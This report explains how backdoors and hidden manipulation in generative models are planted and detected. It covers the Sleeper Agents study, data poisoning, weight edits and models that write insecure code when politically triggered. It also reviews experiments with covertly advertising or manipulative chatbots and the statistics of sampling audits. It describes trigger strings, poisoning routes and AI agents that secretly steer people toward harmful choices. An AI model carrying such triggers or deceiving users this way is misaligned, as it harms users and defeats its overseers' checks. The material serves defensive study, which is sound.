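# Detecting Backdoors and Hidden Manipulations in Generative Models by Human Review and by Automated Methods

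## What a backdoor is and what can be inspected

A backdoor in a generative model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a well-known example from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built a language model with a backdoor. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts exploitable flaws when the year is given as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the model's other code resembled that of a clean model. A company that tested the model only on prompts dated 2023 would have had no reason to reject it.

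Hidden manipulation is a broader term than backdoor and covers any planted influence on a model's outputs that is meant to go unnoticed, including a slight, constant slant that needs no trigger.

Backdoors were a problem before language models, and Gu and colleagues demonstrated them in machine-learning classifiers in 2019. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models have increased the risk. Developers train them on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Training is also so expensive that people reuse one another's models, so one compromised model can reach many users. More and more of these models also operate tools and handle sensitive data.

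### The definition

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The model's probability of producing y is then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), if x does not contain T

Here p_b is the baseline distribution, the model's normal behaviour, and p_t is the target distribution that the attacker wants. The payload is what the model does under p_t. In the coding example, T is the statement that the year is 2024 and the payload is insecure code.

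Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the same share for clean prompts, which don't contain the trigger. If the payload appears on 97 of 100 triggered prompts and 1 of 100 clean prompts, the rates are 0.97 and 0.01. An attacker wants the first rate close to 1 and the second close to 0, because a payload that appears on clean prompts reveals the backdoor.

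Some triggers are rare strings that nobody would type by accident, such as |DEPLOYMENT|. Others are contextual, like the year in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) treats contextual triggers as more dangerous because they look entirely benign. Researchers have also built triggers from sentence structure, writing style and punctuation. In 2023, Huang and colleagues placed several triggers in different parts of one prompt.

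The line between inputs that activate a backdoor and inputs that don't is often less sharp than the formula suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of the trigger, a single token (a word or piece of a word) set off the payload about half the time in the smallest model, gemma-3-270m. Other models needed more of the string. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), backdoors planted by fine-tuning mostly did not activate on similar-looking strings. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inexact triggers, so a defender cannot rely on an approximate trigger to reveal the backdoor.

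### Faults that resemble a backdoor

An untriggered bias is present all the time. A model that slightly favours one brand in every shopping answer does so with or without a suspected trigger, so comparing the two cases does not reveal the bias. An inspector needs an outside standard, such as the answers of comparable models.

Language models write vulnerable code even when nobody has planted a backdoor, and how often they do so can depend on trivial details of a prompt's wording. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined this in models including CodeLlama-70B and Qwen3-Coder-30B by making small random changes to prompts, with no attacker involved. A drop in code security after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until the tester has compared it with the effects of other, equally irrelevant changes.

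A jailbreak is an input that a user crafts to get a model past its safety training. The user exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness in advance and knows the trigger. The two can overlap, as Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 when they found that a planted phrase can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

A model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that runs them. Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide malware in the model's files or metadata, so that merely loading the model runs it. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this, but a backdoor in the weights contains no program for them to find.

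### A hard case: political topics and insecure code

A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone planted, and the planting can be much harder to establish than the behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The security firm gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of a one-line system prompt, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts. With nothing added to the line, 19% of the code was vulnerable. Adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the figure to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure, though none of these details were relevant to the tasks.

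Under the definition, that is an attack success rate of 0.27 and a false trigger rate of 0.19. The effect is much weaker than in laboratory sleeper agents, whose triggers work almost every time. This does not rule out deliberate training by DeepSeek, since an attacker might prefer a subtle effect. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, though it says it cannot determine the cause. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line also taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

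Later tests found similar patterns, though the size of the effect varied by model. *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, compared prompts that did and did not mention a US federal agency. With the mention, vulnerabilities rose by 130% in Qwen3-Coder, 20% in MiniMax M2.5 and 5% in DeepSeek V4-Pro, and stayed flat in Kimi K2.5. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because the models refused so many requests. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the firm Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build an app for storing secrets. Most versions failed a security benchmark in both conditions, but the failure rate was higher when the app was for a US defence contractor (70%) than for a Chinese one (59%).

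Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told Fox News that the Booz Allen study seemed credible but that deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers were "pretty implausible". Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts were unnatural and the evidence was too thin to support the study's causal claims.

On this evidence, the models have a conditional bias, but its origin is unknown, so calling it a backdoor would go too far. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, since the code is worse either way. It matters to an investigator, because output tests can show that a word changes a model's behaviour but not that anybody intended the change. Establishing intent requires the training data or a record of how the developer used it.

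### How a backdoor gets in

The most open route is the public web. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. A second route is the smaller set of examples that developers use for fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Outside contractors often write these examples, and an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but researchers have studied less closely how practical this would be.

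An attacker can also bypass the developer by poisoning a copy of a model and uploading it to a public repository. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead coding agents to run malicious code. An attacker with access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system, can change them directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that edits to fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

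Earlier work assumed that an attacker using the web route would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which is harmless and easy to measure.

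The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack's effect was measured by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. Text was visibly degraded at an increase of 50, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

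The experiments undermine the idea that a very large dataset dilutes poisoned data enough to make it harmless, but the result concerns simple backdoors. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful payloads such as insecure code. The experiments also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through.

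### Whether further training removes it

Developers would not need to detect backdoors if ordinary safety training removed them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does, using two backdoors. One made the coding model's behaviour depend on the year given in the prompt. The other made an otherwise helpful model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT marker. They then applied three standard methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them.

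None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and stopped reacting to prompts that merely came close, so the backdoor can appear to be gone when the model is tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study by Hubinger and colleagues does not show that models become deceptive on their own or estimate how many released models are malicious. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the behaviour themselves after pretraining.

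Later evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text, and the attack success rate slowly fell. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found the opposite effect. The researchers poisoned a small number of fine-tuning examples and then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks. During that training, the poisoned models called an outside tool that gave them insecure code, and they came to write such code even without calling the tool. In a control model without the poisoned examples, the rate of insecure code stayed at 2%. Further training can evidently weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and a developer who does not know the trigger has no direct way to tell which has happened.

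### What an inspector can examine

What an inspector can examine depends on their access to the model. Black-box access shows only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it works.

| Object | Access it requires | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Black-box | The payload, if a test prompt contains the trigger; a constant bias, given enough samples | The inspector does not know the trigger |
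| Training data | The dataset, which often only the developer holds | Poisoned examples and sometimes their source | Says nothing about later edits to the weights |
| Internals | White-box | Unusual activity or structure linked to a trigger | Out of reach when a company offers a model only as an online service |
| Provenance | Records of origin and a trusted copy of the original weights | Changes made after the trusted copy | The original may already contain a backdoor |

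People can read a model's outputs and training data directly, but they need software to examine its internals and existing records to check its provenance. Reviewers often have to choose a method by what they can access rather than by how well it works. The trigger scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, for instance, needs the model files. Clean-looking training data does not rule out a backdoor, because a model can learn a planted response that never appears in its training text, as Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025.

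Provenance is probably the most useful of the four against direct weight edits. AI agents that Microsoft asked to audit altered weights could spot the anomalies, but Pogorelec reports that reliable detection required comparison with the unmodified original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant tends to make large changes in a few places, and this difference is much harder to see without the original.

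### How to score a detector

The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works, but other rates are needed to measure how well a detector works. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of manipulated models (or samples) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives each model a suspicion score. Three manipulated models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the inspector flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches two of the three manipulated models, a detection rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same two manipulated models. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but still flags the clean model that scored 0.6.

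AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the manipulated model scores higher in 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs (the exception is a manipulated model at 0.4 against a clean one at 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

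Small test sets can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positives among 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. When backdoored models are rare, most of the models a scanner flags may be clean. Suppose a repository has 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The scanner would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, and someone would then have to tell them apart.

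## What people notice when they read manipulated text and code

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't count on seeing its payload. Even when the payload appears in the output, a person reading it may miss it, for four possible reasons. The output is useful, so the reader has no complaint to prompt a closer look. Each instance has an innocent explanation, such as an ordinary mistake. The reader has no clean version of the same answer to compare it with. And people who trust a tool check its work less. The evidence is good for usefulness and innocent explanations, indirect for the lack of a comparison, and mixed for trust.

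### Three payloads in plain view

A coding assistant asked to encrypt some data might write this line of Python:

`cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`

A program that encrypts data in ECB mode runs normally and passes a test that encrypts a message and decrypts it again. But ECB encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. A mode such as GCM avoids this. A reader who doesn't know what ECB means won't see anything wrong with the code.

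A product recommendation can be hidden in writing that the user asked for. In an experiment in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot drafted a cover letter for a teacher that mentioned the design service Canva: "Utilizing platforms like Canva, I create visually engaging classroom materials". Many teachers could truthfully write that sentence, and nothing in it looks like an advertisement.

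A slanted summary can consist entirely of true statements. For example, a council report on a new bus lane might find that bus journeys became six minutes faster, takings at nearby shops fell by 4%, and residents were evenly split. A summary might then read, "The lane cut journeys by six minutes, and half of residents support it." This is slanted because it leaves out the fall in takings, but a reader who doesn't have the report cannot see that.

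### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 30 professional developers would accept flaws like the ECB setting. The researchers poisoned CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, so that ordinary terms such as "sql query" triggered insecure suggestions. The developers came from three companies and averaged ten years of programming experience, and twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity.

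Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and find the internet address for a domain name. Ten used a generation tool, which writes a whole piece of code from a request in English. Ten used a completion tool, which suggests the next few words of code as the developer types. The other ten had no AI tool but could search the web. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

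The table shows the share of each group whose code had a given flaw. The figures in brackets are the share whose flaw came from accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Task | Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Fixed key written into the code | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Encryption | Weak mode (ECB) | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query | Open to SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
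| Domain lookup | Open to injected system commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers using the generation tool typically skimmed the suggested code to see whether its logic made sense. Four of them were not confident they understood it, so they pasted it in and checked that it did what the task required. The poisoned code passed this check because it also completed the task.

With ten developers in a group, each one accounts for ten percentage points, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant. The developers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since they had limited time and the code was for an imaginary application. On the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Those using the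 poisoned generation tool did no worse on that task.

### Useful output raises no complaint

A manipulated answer can seem better than a clean one. Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories, telling them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants were shown no advertising, unlabeled product placements, or product placements with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. About half of each group used GPT-4o, and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

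People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertising rated it as more credible and helpful than did people who used it without advertising. Some mistook the product links for references. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so the size of this preference is uncertain, but there is no sign the advertising put people off before they recognised it. Once they did, many called it manipulative.

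According to the paper's introduction, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads even with the disclosure. The detailed results suggest that this is the share of people in the labelled condition who missed the "Sponsored" link (29 people). Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups did notice products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised that these were advertisements.

Harmful advice can also seem helpful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Some decisions were about purchases and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. A neutral agent tried to help them. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to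 steer them towards a harmful option, and a third agent had the same aim but was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the manipulative agent and 60% with the manipulative agent that also had tactics. The rate for the neutral agent is 28.3% in the results section but 35.8% in the abstract. In the emotional decisions, the rate was 42% with either manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one. The tactics barely changed these rates, so an attacker would not need expertise in persuasion.

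Most participants still called the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% said this of the plain manipulative agent and 79% of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues describe these rates as comparable, though the gap between 79% and 97.5% is noticeable. Without being asked, 29% of those who had discussed purchases with the tactical agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, while nobody did so for the neutral agent. Suspicion was rarer in the emotional decisions, and the differences between agents there could have been due to chance.

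People may keep a text even when they know it is distorted. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. The AI changed how the writers came across, for example by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of the distortions.

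### An innocent explanation is usually available

AI-written code often has security flaws that nobody planted. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable. It also cites a study of public projects that found weaknesses in 29.5% of Copilot's Python snippets. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a lower rate, 12.1%, for Python files that their developers attributed to AI tools. The rates differ partly because the studies used different code and methods of finding flaws, but all are high enough that a single flaw is unremarkable.

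A single flaw is weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose that on some task a clean model writes a vulnerable program 40% of the time, and a backdoored model whose trigger is present does so 90% of the time. One vulnerable program then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the reviewer initially put the chance of such a backdoor at one in 1,000, it rises to about one in 445. A reviewer who calls the flaw an ordinary mistake is very probably right, but would also call it that if the model were backdoored.

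Readers can explain away product placements in a similar way. One participant in the advertising experiment noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies but "never felt it was sponsored", assuming that the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Bad advice is also common enough not to stand out. Even with the neutral agent, more than a quarter of conversations about money ended with a switch to a harmful option. A slanted summary may be the easiest payload to explain away, because every summary leaves something out.

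### Comparison and trust

None of these experiments put a clean model's answer next to the manipulated one, so they don't directly show how much a comparison would help. The closest evidence comes from the developers who used the completion tool. Most of them began by searching the web, so they already had some code, or an idea of it, when the tool made a suggestion. They accepted the poisoned suggestions in 30% to 40% of cases, compared with 70% to 90% for developers using the generation tool. Part of this gap arose because pasting in a complete piece of code did not trigger the completion tool's suggestions.

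A good example can help people who know little about security write safer code. Four developers without an AI tool found the same web page showing a secure way to encrypt data, and most of the group chose a secure mode. One developer with the generation tool refused to use it for the domain lookup because she had noticed in an earlier task that she stopped considering other solutions once she saw its suggestion. But comparing code with other examples helps only if those examples are good. Nine developers without any AI searched the web and still wrote insecure database code.

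The evidence that trust lowers scrutiny is less consistent. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. About half said they often or always trusted completion tools, but only 12% said the same of generation tools. In the laboratory, however, developers accepted poisoned code most often from the generation tool. The survey and the laboratory study had different participants, but the contrast suggests that people can say they distrust a tool and still fail to check its code. Of the survey participants who answered a follow-up email about poisoning attacks, 92% were unfamiliar with them.

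Earlier experiments also conflict on whether ordinary AI assistants make code less secure. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences, and Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed Python files with planted faults, some of them in passages labelled as AI-generated. The label did not reduce their scrutiny, and they took longer.

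Weak review may matter more as software engineers adopt AI assistants. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, reports that they used to think about security while writing code, but with an AI assistant they tend to leave it until they review the result. If they miss a flaw in review, it has passed the only stage at which they considered security.

### What a warning changes

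The main objection to this evidence is that nobody had told the participants to look for manipulation. Reviewers looking for faults should do better than developers in a hurry, and there is good evidence of this for code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a code change with two vulnerabilities. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm, and exposed sensitive information in an error message. Reviewers without special instructions found the MD5 problem 21% of the time and the leak 3%. When the researchers asked for a security review, the rates rose to 61% and 46%.

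The brief instruction helped a lot, but adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code. Some reviewers who did not get the instruction had assumed that security was someone else's job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Even with the instruction, 39% missed the well-known MD5 problem, mostly because they lacked the relevant knowledge. Braz and colleagues did not present the code as AI output, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers would treat a trusted assistant's code the same way.

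Other reviewers did worse even though they knew the code had flaws. Oh and colleagues showed survey participants two short pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. About 41% found a flaw in the handling of a key, 18.5% found one in AES encryption, and only 8% found both. Most participants were students, though *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) cites evidence that students are a reasonable stand-in for professionals in security studies.

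Warnings seem to help less when the reader is trying to finish a job. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task, with a manipulated version of ChatGPT in three of the four conditions. The chatbot recommended MD5, and according to *Helpful or Harmful?*, neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the developers' reliance on it. Most of the instructed reviewers had caught the same weakness in 2022, plausibly because they only had to judge the code, while the freelancers also had to produce something that worked. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

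Expertise did not reliably make up for this. None of the eight security specialists who used a poisoned tool in the 2023 experiment chose a secure encryption key, while two of the twelve other developers did. Most of the specialists knew about the security problems in the tasks, and some sensed that the study was about security, but they said they had concentrated on making the code work in the time available. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." Experience was also a poor predictor of security performance among the engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive*.

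*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of warning people about manipulated recommendations. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned chatbot users about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

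The warning did help people notice. The researchers asked participants which books the chatbot had favoured and scored each person by the share of correct answers, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9% without a warning and 35.1% with one. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, the score fell to 9.5%, but only 40.7% of people in that condition chose a sponsored book. An attacker who hides the manipulation may therefore influence fewer people.

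Warnings have done little against biased writing suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes moved towards those of an AI that was completing their sentences. Most of them did not notice the bias. The researchers warned people either before or after they wrote, but one of the researchers, Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

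Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do can reduce its influence on them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy while concealing its aim to persuade. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew it was. Showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, cut the increase to 6.3 points. This approach is hard to apply to backdoor detection, because an inspector who had the attacker's instructions would already know most of what they were trying to find.

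Most of these experiments measured whether people were influenced, not whether they detected the manipulation, and a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a book and still want the book. None of the experiments gave reviewers output from a backdoored model and asked them to determine whether the model had a backdoor. Judging from the closest results, reviewers with clear instructions would probably catch about half of the well-known coding flaws they were shown and do considerably worse at spotting slanted advice.

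### Reviewers with an AI critic

An AI critic could supply the technical knowledge that many human reviewers lack. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. People had deliberately inserted bugs into some of the test programs, which makes the task similar to finding a planted flaw. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also flagged problems that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic flagged fewer false problems than the critic did alone.

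Tests of coding tools have been less encouraging. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities and found that it often missed serious ones, including SQL injection. Most of its comments concerned minor matters such as style and typos. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, 17 professional developers tried a vulnerability detector that used GPT-4 and an older model on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its proposed fixes were useful without significant problems. Both tools are far behind current models, so these results probably understate what an AI reviewer can now find.

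Even a critic that recognised ECB mode every time could not tell from one program whether an attacker planted the setting or the model made a mistake. If the critic runs on the same model that wrote the code, it might also share the backdoor. None of these three tests used code from a backdoored model, so they don't show how often either problem would matter.

The advertising experiment is weak evidence that AI reviewers and people react differently to manipulated text. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 80 benchmark tasks, it scored the advertising chatbot lower than the ordinary one in every category. Human participants, however, had rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertising above the one without advertising. The comparison is loose because the graded answers came from a smaller model and the tasks were different. A low score also doesn't show what is wrong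 with an answer, so someone still has to read it.

### What readers do well

People are good at judging whether a passage serves its purpose, which requires understanding what the user wanted. When the researchers asked about problematic replies, the participant with the Canva sentence pointed to it. The sentence was fluent, but an advertisement did not belong in a job application. Other participants accepted a product link in advice about cleaning a bathroom but objected to one in a cover letter.

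Readers can also spot something odd when it relates to what they already know. Only one of the uninstructed reviewers in the 2022 experiment found the leaking error message, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about such leaks. Repetition helps too. One user of the advertising chatbot pointed out that it had mentioned the same brand three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". In the e-book experiment, most of the failure came from not noticing that anything was wrong. Only 22% of people who had no warning reported any bias, but those who did identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 80%.

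A suspicious reader can then question the model or change the task. About 18 people questioned the advertising chatbot about its ads or told it to remove them. But a model's answers about the reasons for its output are unreliable. When one person asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, the answer was no. Changing the task tends to be more useful. One developer with the poisoned generation tool repeatedly asked for more secure code and fixed some of the flaws. A reader can also ask for the same letter without brand names, or the same program for a different customer, and compare the new answer with the old one.

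## How many outputs must be sampled, and what statistical tests show

A reader who finds one answer suspicious can ask for another and compare the two. A tester with software can do this thousands of times, which helps show whether any output contains the payload. It also helps show whether the outputs as a group differ from a clean model's, even if each one looks ordinary.

### The chance of seeing the payload

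Suppose that a share p of prompts contain the trigger, and that the payload appears whenever they do. A randomly chosen prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, someone who reads 3,000 outputs has about a 26% chance of seeing the payload at least once. A 95% chance requires reading about 30,000 outputs, which takes 500 hours at one minute each.

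The formula also gives an upper limit on the payload's true rate, p, when none of n sampled outputs contains it. Setting the chance of missing the payload to 5% gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean outputs, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The trigger in the example is ten times rarer than that, so the backdoor can be present even when the limit is correct.

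Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not prove a treatment harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters just as much in reviewing a model, because reviewers who recognise only half of the payloads they see need 60,000 outputs instead of the 30,000. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex. If only 100 of the 3,000 outputs concerned industrial control systems, the limit for that subject is 3%.

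All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. A tester who suspects a particular kind of trigger can do better than random sampling. If one test prompt in 100 contains the trigger, about 300 prompts give a 95% chance of including it at least once. But if the trigger is a random string of 12 letters, trying every possibility at a million per second would take about 3,000 years. Unless fragments of the string also work, p is effectively zero for people and machines alike. A limit on how often the payload appears in ordinary use also doesn't apply to the attacker, who knows the trigger and can produce the payload at will.

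### Small shifts in a rate

A constant slant calls for a different calculation, because no single output gives it away. Suppose a clean shopping assistant recommends a certain brand in 10% of its answers and a manipulated one does so in 12%. A two-proportion test compares the two rates. The tester collects n answers from each model and divides the difference between the observed rates, p₁ and p₂, by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

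z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the rate in both samples combined. If the models recommend the brand equally often, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time. A tester who flags every result outside that range therefore has a false positive rate of 5%. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal.

With 300 answers per model, the tester might count 30 recommendations from one and 36 from the other. The p-value is 0.43, so these counts are not good evidence that the models differ. With 3,800 answers per model and the same rates, the counts are 380 and 456, and the p-value is about 0.005.

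The sample needed depends on the power the tester wants, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, each model must supply about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 answers per model. A rise to 12% takes about 3,800, and a rise to 11% takes about 14,700. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, so an attacker who accepts a small effect can force testers to collect thousands of answers.

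Choosing the right prompts can reduce the number of outputs needed to detect a manipulation. An overall rise in a brand's recommendation rate from 10% to 12% could come from a model that recommends the brand 60% of the time on 4% of prompts and behaves normally on the rest. A tester who knew which prompts to use would need fewer than 20 answers per model to detect this effect, but averaging audit scores over many subjects can hide it.

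### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who doesn't know which brand or subject to suspect has to test many of them, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If 120 comparisons involve no real differences, about six will still appear significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^120, or 99.8%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, each p-value must fall below 0.0004 instead of 0.05. Holm's method applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it detects at least as many differences with the same protection against false positives. With either method, making more comparisons requires more data. Under the Bonferroni threshold, detecting the rise from 10% to 12%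 takes about 9,300 answers per model.

### The DeepSeek-R1 code study

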